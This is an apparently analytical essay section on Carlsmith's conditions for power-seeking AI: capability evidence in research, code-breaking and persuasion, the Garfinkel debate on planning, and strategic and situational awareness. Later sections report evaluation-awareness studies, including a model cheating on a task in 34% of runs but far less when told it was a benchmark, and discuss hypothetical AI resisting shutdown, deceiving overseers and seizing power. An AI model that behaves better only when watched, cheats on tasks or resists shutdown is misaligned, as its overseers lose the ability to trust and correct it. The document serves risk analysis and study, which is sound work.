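A more serious limit is that every task came with a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the drop statistically, and the experts never attempted the harder version, but a drop is what one would expect. People had also chosen the problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) separately tested models' judgment about which work is worth doing by having them compare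 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans.

The tasks in TasteVal used a single chip and required no real-time coordination with other agents, so they are very unlike developing a space station. The results show roughly expert or better performance at choosing experiments in one branch of engineering, but not that a system could run an AI laboratory, let alone design and build hardware.

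### Hacking

In September 2026, AI agents helped break two records in code-breaking. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Recovering the primes from the product is extremely hard, and anyone who does so can read the messages. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports using Claude to factor an 896-bit challenge number on September 19. The previous record had stood for only 16 days, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Before those two results, the public record had been 829 bits since 2020.

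The human contribution was substantial. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and the work took ten days and about 30 processor-years of computing. Weis chose the target, and the method was not new. Weis and Claude, with a lot of spare hardware, outdid every earlier public effort, but this does not show that an AI system can outdo the best humans by itself.

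The record also brings less power than it might seem to, because much of the internet relies on 2048-bit keys, which Ivezic says remain out of reach of conventional computers. A cryptographic discovery that Anthropic made public in November shows the same gap between intellectual achievement and practical power. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'*, reports that a US government source called the work theoretical, and that Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT said it would not threaten today's encryption.

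Hackers usually look for mistakes in software or steal passwords, then move from one machine to the next while trying to stay hidden from the network's defenders. They seldom get in by factoring keys. A factoring record tests none of their usual methods, so the evidence from code-breaking can't show whether an AI system is better than the best human hackers, let alone whether it could automate a whole attack.

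### Persuasion

The strongest direct comparison between AI and top human performers is in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

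The toughest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI systems still led by 4.1 points. Across the first two experiments, no individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

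Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how quickly. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply on average and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The tie doesn't count against the AI for Carlsmith's purposes, because a system trying to win people over would have no reason to accept those limits. But the advantage might shrink in speech, where the AI couldn't deliver its replies almost instantly, or with people who don't read long messages.

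Such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of human opponent. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chatbots moved opinions on immigration by 0.203 points on its scale, compared with 0.135 for a human advocate. But the advocate appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds and could not respond to anyone. Beating such a video is much weaker evidence of advanced capability than beating champion debaters in live conversation.

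Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could change people's actions as well as their stated opinions. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children. Canvassers probably work mostly by talking, so they may have been less persuasive over text chat than they usually are, but the difference is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

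In a text conversation, AI persuades better than some of the best available humans and does all of the work itself. Gaining power through persuasion usually takes more. The experimenters supplied the topic, the instructions and a participant who had agreed to chat, whereas a political campaign has to decide whom to approach and get their attention, and a lobbyist may need years to earn a minister's trust. But software can talk to millions of people at once, and hundreds of millions already use chatbots every week. A modest advantage per conversation could bring considerable influence at that scale, especially in a close election.

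### Business, military and political strategy

Strategy is the hardest domain to test, because nobody can rerun a war or an election to see whether a different plan would have worked. If a company that follows an AI system's advice doubles its profits, the cause may be the advice, the staff who carried it out or a rival's mistake. Governments also have good reasons to keep their best military evidence secret.

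Long-running business simulations avoid some of these problems. A model might manage an imaginary shop for a simulated year, setting prices and ordering stock, with its final bank balance as the score. This can show whether the model keeps pursuing its goal over thousands of decisions. But simulated customers follow rules that the designers wrote, whereas real competitors and regulators adapt to what a company does. A high score would show performance above the best humans only if excellent managers had played the same simulation. Even then, the model might not be able to run a real business.

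Results from other domains give some reason to expect strategy to be difficult for current systems. Strategists rarely get a fast, reliable score, and models in TasteVal appeared to do worse without one. Strategists also have to notice when their own assumptions are wrong, and failure to do this was a common weakness in the projects that You and colleagues examined. These are only analogies, since a model that is weak at testing a physical theory might still be very good at anticipating a rival's next move.

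### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

In their safety frameworks, AI companies name capabilities that could lead to severe harm and set thresholds at which they would need stronger safeguards. Like Carlsmith's definition, these thresholds link a level of skill in some domain to what someone, or the system itself, could do in the world with it.

Jaffe and Sherburn note that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all treat automated AI research as a capability to track. It falls under scientific research and engineering on Carlsmith's list, which has no separate entry for it. It matters because if AI systems can improve AI software without much human help, each generation could speed up work on the next, and abilities in every other domain might then grow quickly even with a fixed supply of chips.

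Some risk assessments also cover persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes it among its tests and summarizes an experiment on nine controversial topics in which more generally capable models were also more persuasive. This suggests that a developer can't assume a model's persuasiveness will stay below a threshold just because nobody is training for it.

Carlsmith's definition is meant to identify systems that could be dangerous if they sought power for themselves. Companies setting thresholds also have to worry about customers who misuse a model, and a model can help an untrained person do something dangerous while remaining far worse than the best expert. Companies need time to prepare safeguards too, which is a reason to set a threshold below the point of danger. A model can therefore cross one of these thresholds without having advanced capability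 in Carlsmith's sense.

Turning a threshold into a test raises the same difficulties as his definition. Suppose a company decided to add safeguards once a model could replace its research staff. A compute multiplier of 2.3 would be relevant but not enough to decide the question, because it doesn't measure the ability to choose problems or coordinate a large team. The company would also have to look at how its researchers spend their time and which decisions they no longer need to make.

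### Which domains meet the bar

If the tasks are whole fields of work, as the names on Carlsmith's list suggest, the evidence doesn't show that AI meets the bar in any of them. AI falls short in scientific research and engineering because people still choose the problems and do much of the work of judging and using the results. Whether it meets the bar in hacking and strategy remains open, because an AI system could be better than the best human hackers or strategists without factoring records or simulations showing it.

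If smaller tasks can count, persuasion in text conversations is the strongest candidate. AI outperformed champions at it and carried out the whole task, and the skill could plausibly bring power in today's world if someone used it on a large enough scale. Calculations in theoretical physics and proofs in mathematics meet the first two conditions about as well, but they are less directly linked to power because other people or systems must put the results to use.

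Carlsmith chose to set the bar low, which gives some support to the more generous reading, even though that reading could include systems that are excellent at conversation but unable to take over anything. The stricter reading may not exclude current systems for long. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of the models' final results has been doubling only about every 15 months.

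## Agentic planning: predicting outcomes and choosing between them

An agentic planner predicts the outcomes of its options and chooses between them on that basis. Carlsmith thinks agentic planning is not very different from "agency", but he prefers a term that includes "planning" because people use "trying" loosely. For example, they would much more readily say that a microwave is trying to warm your food than that it is planning to.

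### From prediction to action

Carlsmith's standard examples of agentic planning are all human: planning and taking a trip from New York to San Francisco, working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down, and designing a component of a particle collider. In each case, the person uses a world model to predict what the available options would lead to, ranks those outcomes by their objective, and carries out the option that ranks highest. They choose again if events don't match the prediction. Some computer programs literally do this, either by searching through possible sequences of actions and scoring each one, or by starting from the desired result and working backward to something they can do now.

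*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for several things, including learned simulators and video generators, and that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment. For example, a traveler needs to know about timetables and delays, but not how a jet engine works.

Suppose a woman in New York wants to attend a wedding in San Francisco on Saturday afternoon. She could take a nonstop flight, a cheaper flight that changes planes in Denver, or a train that leaves several days earlier. Her world model gives the chance that each option gets her there on time, and her objective scores each outcome by whether she makes it to the wedding and how much money and time the trip takes. The numbers are invented.

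| Route | Chance of arriving on time | Score if on time | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstop flight | 95% | 80 | 0 | 76 |
| Flight via Denver | 80% | 90 | 10 | 74 |
| Train | 90% | 65 | −15 | 57 |

The expected score weights each outcome by its probability. For the flight via Denver it is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74. The nonstop flight has the highest expected score, so she books it. On Saturday morning the airline warns that the plane has a fault, and she now puts her chance of arriving on time at 60%. The expected score of the nonstop flight drops to 48. If she can switch tickets for free, she will take the flight via Denver instead. The train is no longer an option because it left days ago. Her objective stayed the same, and she changed her plan only because her predictions changed.

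This way of choosing is known as maximizing expected utility:

a* = argmax over a of Σ P(o | a) U(o), with the sum taken over all outcomes o

Here a is an option, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the planner takes that option, and U(o) is the score of that outcome. The planner picks a*, the option with the highest total.

Carlsmith doesn't require a planner to multiply probabilities by scores, and he tried to avoid relying on the idea that AI systems maximize a utility function. Another traveler might book the flight via Denver because it's the first route she finds with at least a 75% chance of getting her there on time. Someone else might refuse to fly on principle and take the train. Neither does the calculation, but both predict where their options lead and choose by some criteria, so both are agentic planners.

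### Close enough to predict by

People dispute whether even humans really use a model to predict results and then choose between them. For Carlsmith's purposes, humans only need to do something "close enough" to this for others to predict their behavior by assuming that they do. If you know that the traveler wants to be at the wedding and has just heard about the fault, you can predict, without knowing anything about her brain, that she will look for another flight. Carlsmith applies the same standard to AI systems, whatever algorithm they run and however they store their models.

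A system can be a planner even if all its parts are very simple. All complex thinking consists of many simpler steps, so we can't tell whether a whole system resembles someone planning a trip just from finding if-then rules inside it, even rules as basic as the reflex that pulls your hand away from a hot stove. Carlsmith treats the resemblance as a matter of degree that depends partly on how sophisticated and flexible the system's models and plans are.

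Unfamiliar situations are the best test of this standard, because a system that plans and one that acts from habit often behave alike in familiar ones. A squirrel that buries nuts looks as though it is preparing for winter. If it were planning, you would expect it to stop once it learned that somebody would feed it every day until spring, whereas you would expect a squirrel acting on instinct to continue. Carlsmith mentions squirrels as a case where people could easily assume more planning than there is.

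The standard is harder to apply when treating a system as a planner predicts only some of its behavior. For a game-playing system, it might predict the moves well without telling you what the system would do if it could get more computers. Carlsmith's argument relies on predictions about what systems would do when they could gain power. He expects a system to seek power by default if power would serve its problematic objective and its models put it in a position to see this. He says he tried to define his concepts so that such predictions would be valid, and warns that weaker versions of the concepts may not support them. It would be a mistake to call a system a planner because doing so predicts its moves in a game, and then assume that it also predicts whether the system would seek power.

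### What a planner can do without

Besides expected utility, Carlsmith lists a number of things that people might associate with agents but that his definition doesn't require:

- Objectives do not have to be explicit, simple, constant or long-term. A system could care only about the next ten minutes.
- The system does not have to plan in every situation, and it may be hard for observers to tell when it is planning.
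- It does not have to be able to modify itself or go on learning after training.
- It does not have to act in the outside world. A system that can only answer questions may qualify, and so may one that only plans how to divide its own computing effort.
- Its planning does not have to be open-ended. A system may have no objective until somebody gives it a task, and it may plan only a single action.

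The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI alignment, called this a very broad definition that lacks many of the usual connotations of "agent". It is broad enough to cover some planners that have little reason to seek power. In his 2025 essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith treats a long enough time horizon as a separate condition for the kind of power-seeking he worries about. For example, an AI system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might see that extra computers would help, but have no time to hack into them.

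### Why writing a plan is not enough

A language model can write an excellent itinerary from New York to San Francisco, or a business plan, without being an agentic planner. The itinerary describes actions for the traveler, while the model's own action is to produce the text. If it produced the text only because similar words tend to follow similar requests, it did not choose the text for what would happen after someone read it.

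Suppose instead that a travel company trained a model to increase its hotel bookings, and that the model learned to predict how customers would respond to different itineraries and to write the one that would sell the most rooms. That model would be an agentic planner, even if it could only write text and its itinerary matched the first model's word for word.

This distinction was one reason Carlsmith preferred his own definition of APS systems to Garfinkel's simpler one. In his replies to Garfinkel's review for Open Philanthropy, he pointed out that an oracle-like system could predict which actions would bring it power without using those predictions to pursue anything. He wanted his definition to exclude such systems.

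The 2025 essay separates the ability to plan from behavior that planning drives. A language model might be able to plan while something else determines its output on a given occasion. Carlsmith also adds the condition that the system's later behavior be coherent enough to carry out the plan it chose, instead of abandoning it for some other priority. The 2021 definition, under which planners make *and execute* plans, already implied this to some extent, but the newer version makes it easier to say what is missing when an agent plans well and then loses track of what it was doing.

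### Planning as practice in the head

Garfinkel's main disagreement with Carlsmith about planning comes from his idea of planning, which is loosely based on the standard reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A draft of the book's chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* defines planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy.

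The chapter illustrates this with an experiment in which a simulated agent had to find its way through a maze with 47 positions. The agent learned from every move it made, and between moves it could also rehearse by recalling a position and a move it had tried there, looking up in its model what had followed, and learning from this as if it had just happened again. Without rehearsal, the agent needed about 25 trips to find a nearly optimal route. With five rehearsed moves for each real one, it needed about five trips, and with 50 it needed only three. Halfway through the second trip, the agent that never rehearsed had learned only the last step before the goal, while the agent that rehearsed most had worked out much of the route.

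In Garfinkel's view, a planner can get better at some tasks without any new experience of the world. If he had to run a series of errands immediately, he might take an inefficient route, but with time to plan he would probably find a better one. AlphaGo can also do this when it uses *tree search*, which simulates the outcomes of different sequences of moves. A longer search generally leads to a better move.

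Without the search, AlphaGo is a neural network that turns a board position into a move. The network is *feedforward*, which means information passes through its layers once, from input to output. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while it plays. It can't use extra time to improve its choice. Garfinkel wrote that he couldn't see how a network like this could plan, however large it was and however long its training. He was more open to the idea that networks with loops could, because they can carry the results of one step of computation into the next.

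Carlsmith thought this put a strange emphasis on changing the policy. He wanted to know how a system makes a particular decision. A fixed network might represent several possible moves in its early layers, estimate what each would lead to in the middle layers, and output the best one. Carlsmith would call this planning even though the network's mapping from positions to moves never changed. He saw no reason in principle why such a network couldn't do whatever people do when they plan a trip.

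### Joe-planning and Ben-planning

Carlsmith published Garfinkel's review and several others in December 2021 as *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and the argument continued in the comments. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, suggested that if people kept making AlphaGo's network bigger and training it for longer, it would eventually simulate moves internally, because that would be the simplest way to score well. Garfinkel conceded that this was conceivable on a looser idea of planning, but probably only with a huge number of layers. He doubted that eight layers would be enough for much planning, which tends to require many sequential steps. Kokotajlo agreed about the eight layers, and noted that people spend seconds or minutes on such thinking, at something like 100 sequential steps per second. A third commenter replied that a search gets much of its benefit from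 the first few positions it examines, and that designers can run the same layers repeatedly. Only experiments on trained networks can show how much planning they do in a single pass.

Carlsmith then proposed calling the two ideas *Joe-planning* and *Ben-planning*. In Joe-planning, a system runs something like simulations, and they help determine, in the right way, what it does. In Ben-planning, running something like simulations changes and improves the system's overall policy. To tell them apart, he suggested giving a system the same problem twice. If simulations from the first attempt can help it do better on the second, it is Ben-planning. People generally do both, since thinking about a problem one day usually helps with it the next.

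This test doesn't fit Garfinkel's main example very well. *Decision-Time Planning*, a set of unsigned notes on reinforcement learning, distinguishes decision-time planning, which selects one action and then discards most of the work, from background planning, which improves the policy for all situations. AlphaGo's search during a game is the first kind. If AlphaGo met the same position in a later game, it would have to search again and would have no particular reason to play better. By Carlsmith's test, AlphaGo with tree search would therefore be Joe-planning but not Ben-planning, although Garfinkel offered it as a clear case of what he meant by planning.

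AlphaGo's search lets it make better decisions when it has more time, which neither label captures. Carlsmith says that the ability to give a system more thinking time is largely separate from his distinction. It therefore helps to consider three features of a system instead of two.

| | Chooses by simulated results | Improves with more thinking time | Keeps the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's network alone | Disputed | No | No |
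| AlphaGo with tree search | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Maze agent that rehearses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person planning errands | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Carlsmith thinks the risk argument needs only Joe-planning. The idea that agents will seek power because it is useful makes the most sense to him if they run simulations that let them notice its usefulness. He accepts that a system could seek power in other ways, since training might instill crude habits that happen to favor gathering resources. But the power-seeking AI systems he imagines notice that power would help them while they model the world to achieve their goals.

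This could happen without any Ben-planning. Suppose a company has built several Joe-planners, none of which sought power, and then trains a new one that can run more sophisticated simulations. On some inputs, the new system predicts that gaining power would serve its objective, and it either tries to gain it or starts to deceive the people in charge of it. Its policy has not changed since training ended, but the company hadn't seen what the policy would do in those situations.

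Carlsmith nevertheless finds systems that learn by planning scarier. A Ben-planner can change its policy on its own without new data, so it may come to behave in ways its developers never saw in testing. He links this to a broader danger from systems that keep learning, which his report treats as a separate risk factor. Garfinkel also had some sympathy for the idea that planning in his sense would substantially increase the risk, because a system could change its behavior a great deal without anybody noticing. However, he described himself as fairly confused about the significance of this kind of planning.

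### What planning adds to trial and error

Garfinkel also asked why planning should be one of the three key properties. He argued that a system could in principle learn from real experience any policy it could reach by planning. If keeping your queen is useful in chess, a system that plays enough games will learn to protect its queen without ever simulating a game. With enough practice, AlphaGo without its search could play as well as AlphaGo with it. Planning is therefore not inherently tied to any particular kind of behavior, and a system that plans need not act more like an agent than one that doesn't.

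Planning is still useful when experience is scarce, as the maze agents showed. Garfinkel accepted this but replied that it makes planning only a rough sign of how capable a system is, and Carlsmith's definition already includes advanced capability as a separate property.

Carlsmith answered with tasks that leave no time to learn by trial and error, such as building a working car from unfamiliar materials by a deadline after arriving on a new planet, or developing a new kind of nanotechnology with limited time and resources. He found it very hard to see how a system could do either without predicting the results of its actions from a detailed model. Garfinkel's claim about what learning can achieve in principle may be true, but it depends on more practice than these tasks allow. Taking power from humanity is similar, because a system could hardly practice it thousands of times in the real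 world without people intervening.

This reply has limits, some of which Carlsmith acknowledges. People have often been wrong to claim that AI systems will need the abilities humans use for a task, and he says he has been surprised by how much systems seem able to do without obvious planning. Planning in an unfamiliar place also requires a model that is accurate there. In another experiment in *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a shortcut opened in a maze after 3,000 steps, and two of the three planning agents never used it. Because their models didn't include the shortcut, more planning made them less likely to discover it.

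Learning and planning may also be harder to separate in very general systems. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, whether or not anybody designed it to plan. The proof assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, and it recovers the model from the agent's choices. In a simplified example, if an agent crosses a bridge to reach some destinations but takes a detour to reach others, you can estimate how reliable it expects the bridge to be.

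*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. According to the paper, the original theorem's bound on the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of steps of reasoning the agent's goals require, so goals that require four times as many steps halve the bound.

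The theorem weakens Garfinkel's contrast for agents that pursue many different goals, because any such agent that learns well enough would already have a world model. It doesn't obviously apply to a Go network that has learned only to win. It also doesn't prove that an agent *uses* its model to choose what to do, which agentic planning requires, because a model that outsiders can reconstruct from an agent's choices may play no part in how the agent makes them.

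Garfinkel also thought planning matters because it can hide changes in behavior. A system that learned to murder by trial and error would fail, adjust and try again, which would presumably alarm somebody. Garfinkel compared it to a Bond villain who could learn to take over the world only in the way that people learn to ride a bicycle. Somebody would almost certainly stop the villain after one of the early failures. Similarly, it is hard to imagine a house-cleaning robot gradually becoming a competent conqueror without going through some obviously worrying stages. But if the robot went through those stages in a simulation that its developers couldn't interpret, they might never see them. Garfinkel was not sure that planning would push a system in that direction, and thought it would depend on how the planning worked.

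Carlsmith also considered whether the argument could work without planning. If a system promotes some result across a wide range of complex circumstances, one might expect it to do the same in new circumstances, and to seek power if that would promote the result. Carlsmith thinks this version is possible but weaker, especially if training has penalized any visible power-seeking. In that case, the system may have learned to avoid power as generally as it learned to bring about the result.

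Trial and error can also teach a system how to plan. Carlsmith points out that such a system could then plan behavior that training had never rewarded. Developers could watch every trial and see only harmless plans, because the situation that would make a harmful plan attractive had not yet come up.

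## Strategic awareness: modeling power and one's own situation

A planner can only choose among outcomes that its world model lets it predict. AlphaGo examines many possible futures before it moves, but they differ only in where the stones are on a board. A planner with strategic awareness can also consider futures in which it has more money, more computers or more control over people.

Carlsmith's rough test for this property includes a question about shutdown as well as the one about computing power. The system should also be able to predict, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Its models have to be "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" for such predictions.

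### What the world model has to cover

Suppose a laboratory gives an AI agent a month to find a better battery material. To predict what would happen if it had more computing power, the agent has to know that extra processors would speed up its search, that they belong to a cloud company that charges by the hour, that the laboratory's director must approve large bills, and how many more materials it could simulate if the director agreed. To predict what would happen if it tried to avoid being turned off, it has to know that shutdown would end its search, that the staff would probably notice any interference, and that they would then have a good reason to try harder to stop it.

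"About as well as humans can" is a modest standard. People are often wrong about what a coup or a company takeover will lead to, so a system doesn't need great foresight to match them. Carlsmith doesn't say which humans he means, and a diplomat would predict the results of a coup very differently from a teenager. He accepts that strategic awareness comes in degrees, and some reviewers of his report found the property vague. As with planning, he applies the "close enough" standard and doesn't require any particular mechanism.

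AlphaGo had no strategic awareness, and being far better at Go would not have given it any. Its engineers knew that more computing power would help it, but AlphaGo could not represent this because no move in Go provides more computing power. Unplugging the machine halfway through a game would stop it from winning, but none of the futures it examined included being unplugged.

Self-driving cars are a less obvious case because their models include people. A car has to predict whether a pedestrian will step off the curb, and it might predict that other drivers will let it through if it edges into a junction. This is a kind of influence over people, but it lasts only a few seconds. As Carlsmith understands these cars, their models don't represent who could take them off the road or what their operator could do with a larger fleet.

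A strategically aware system must use its models in planning, which excludes systems that have the right knowledge but never apply it. For example, a delivery company might have two separate programs. One is a language model that answers staff questions and can explain in detail what would happen if the company bought its largest rival. The other plans routes to minimize driving time and never queries the language model, so the knowledge of power has no effect on its plans. If an engineer then lets the route planner query the language model about which purchases or contracts would shorten deliveries, the combined system might become strategically aware, even though neither program has learned anything new.

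### Knowing about power and knowing about oneself

*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, for example that it is an AI system and that somebody is testing it. A system can have this knowledge without knowing how power works, and vice versa, though people often confuse the two. Similarly, a doctor could understand the disease in an anonymous case report without realizing that she is the patient.

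A warehouse robot could have situational awareness without strategic awareness. Suppose its software includes a setting that shows whether it is in a simulator or a real warehouse, and it plans faster routes in the simulator because it can't hurt anyone there. The robot correctly represents that it is a robot and whether it is being tested. But its world model contains only shelves, boxes and obstacles, so it couldn't work out what would happen if it controlled the warehouse's bank account.

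The opposite combination could occur in an AI agent that runs a company in a simulation. Researchers built the simulation to test the agent, which thinks the company is real. The agent accurately predicts that buying a supplier would let it put pressure on its competitors, and that the board could switch it off if it lost too much money. It uses these predictions to decide what to buy. It understands power well enough to be strategically aware, but it is wrong about its own circumstances.

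The two kinds of knowledge overlap. An agent that believed it was a human manager could predict what more computing power would allow, but it would misjudge what would happen if people tried to turn it off, because it would expect to be fired. Carlsmith's criterion therefore requires some self-knowledge, including knowing that people can switch the system off, but the system doesn't need to know whether a particular task is a test.

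Knowledge of power could give a planner a reason to seek it, and situational awareness could affect when it does so. A planner that understood power but couldn't tell tests from real use would have no reason to behave better in tests, so its developers would have a fair chance of seeing the problem before they deployed it. If it could tell the difference, good behavior in tests would be weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

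### How situational awareness entered the argument

Carlsmith cites a closely related concept, "big-picture strategic awareness", from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of misaligned AI. Carlsmith's 2021 definition emphasized power, while Yudkowsky's version combined both kinds of knowledge. It covered an AI system's understanding that it runs on a computer, that programmers can change what is on that computer, and that there is a large world outside that might matter to its goals.

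Later versions of the argument, such as Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), put more emphasis on self-knowledge. Cotra, whose forecasts Carlsmith had used, imagined a company that trains a model on a wide range of tasks and has people rate the results. Knowledge of how the training works and what the raters like would help the model get high ratings, so training would tend to encourage it. The company would then have trouble distinguishing a model whose goal was to help from one that had learned what earns a good rating.

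*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the same term to mean roughly the ability to recognize which general knowledge applies to one's own circumstances and to use it when choosing actions. Like Carlsmith's definition, this one requires more than knowing the facts.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) uses situational awareness in place of strategic awareness when it summarizes the argument. It lists the properties that AI systems would need before misaligned power-seeking could threaten humanity. They would have to perform many important tasks at or above human level, pursue goals consistently over long periods, and know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. The list doesn't separately mention knowledge of what they would gain from power.

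A system that could do many important jobs as well as people would probably also understand power well, so the omission may make little practical difference. It matters more when deciding what counts as a precondition for power-seeking. Carlsmith's definition better handles the company-running agent that mistakes a simulation for reality, which fails Hadshar's condition but could still try to take power. If its developers concluded that it was safe because it lacked situational awareness, and then put it in charge of a real company, its false belief that it was running a real company would become true.

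Hadshar's condition is more useful for explaining why people might fail to catch a dangerous system in time. Researchers have also developed many tests for situational awareness, so much of the evidence below is about that property, which is related to but not the same as the strategic awareness in Carlsmith's definition.

### How training on text supplies both kinds of knowledge

Language models learn by predicting text, much of it from the internet. Suppose a news story begins, "After the bank froze its accounts, the company..." A model that has learned what happens to companies without money will predict "could not pay its staff" rather than "opened twelve new shops". Training adjusts the model toward better predictions, and therefore toward representing the effects of losing money. The model learns about power in the same way from stories about elections, strikes, mergers and wars, without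 anyone having to decide to teach it. To keep this knowledge out, a developer would have to remove a great deal of history, news and fiction, which would make the model worse at much of the work that customers want.

In 2021 it was less clear that useful AI systems would acquire such knowledge. Carlsmith pointed out that tasks such as translating languages and classifying proteins didn't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, and that specialized systems might need less of either. But he also thought that both properties would be useful for many tasks, that building systems with them might be the most efficient way to get valuable work done, and that they might emerge as byproducts of sophistication. Language models support the byproduct idea, at least for knowledge, since a model that can translate a contract can usually also explain what might happen to a company that broke it.

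A model can learn a lot about language models in general from its training text, which includes research papers about how companies train and test them, news stories about earlier models, and examples of test questions. To have situational awareness, it must also recognize that these facts apply to itself. Developers help by training models to give their own name and maker, and the instructions at the start of a task often include the date and a list of available tools. The model has to infer the rest, much as an office worker might guess that a suspicious email is a drill by the company's security team because it looks too much like the examples in last month's training course.

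### Tests of what models know about themselves

*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024) introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, an early attempt to measure this knowledge systematically. It includes questions about what a model is, and tasks in which the model has to recognize text it wrote, predict its own behavior or follow instructions that depend on knowing that it is a language model. The dataset is broad, but it mostly checks for correct answers, and a model could give some of these because its developer trained it to describe itself in those words, without ever using the facts for anything else. The dataset also wasn't designed to test whether a model understands power.

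Needham and colleagues state their main finding in the title of their paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models records of conversations and agent tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked the models to tell them apart. Because the records included real use, a model couldn't do well by calling everything a test. However, the question itself tells the model what to look for, and a model that can recognize a test when asked might not consider the possibility otherwise.

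*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, comes closer to testing Carlsmith's requirement that knowledge guide plans. Its agent tasks are designed so that a model must work out facts about its own deployment and act on them. Success shows that a model can use what it knows about itself, but not that it would do so when the task didn't require it, or that it could foresee the effects of gaining more power.

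By late 2026, leading models often considered, without being asked, whether they were being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) collects results from these tests that bear on whether people can monitor AI agents. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

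The model's suspicion was correct, but the 96% doesn't measure how well it can *distinguish* tests from real use. For that, one would also need to know how often it has the same suspicion in real use. Imagine two models, each of which spends half its time in tests. The first suspects a test in 96% of tests and 95% of real tasks. The second suspects one in 70% of tests and 5% of real tasks. The chance that a suspicion is correct is

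share of tests that raise suspicion ÷ (share of tests that raise suspicion + share of real tasks that raise suspicion)

For the first model this is 0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.95), or about 50%, which is no better than guessing. For the second it is 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.05), or about 93%. The second model understands its situation much better, although it suspects a test less often. A careful agent might also begin every task by briefly considering the possibility that it is being tested, without believing that it is.

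A model's written reasoning can also leave out some of what it is aware of. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, was often aware of being evaluated but did not always say so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A low rate of written suspicion therefore would not show that a model had failed to notice it was being evaluated.

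### Whether the knowledge guides what models do

Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of a test affects a model's decisions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An AI investigator examines records of automated behavioral audits using interpretability tools, which read some of a model's internal activity. A judge then scores each record from 1 to 10. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence of awareness is weak, or the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of its records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

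This is better evidence about planning than the AISI figure, because it concerns the link between knowledge and action. The two percentages come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. A model that phrased an answer more carefully and one that abandoned a harmful plan could both score high. The method also depends on tools that may misread the model's internal activity.

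Another approach is to tell a model that it is being tested and see how its behavior changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this using a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stronger safeguards against misuse.

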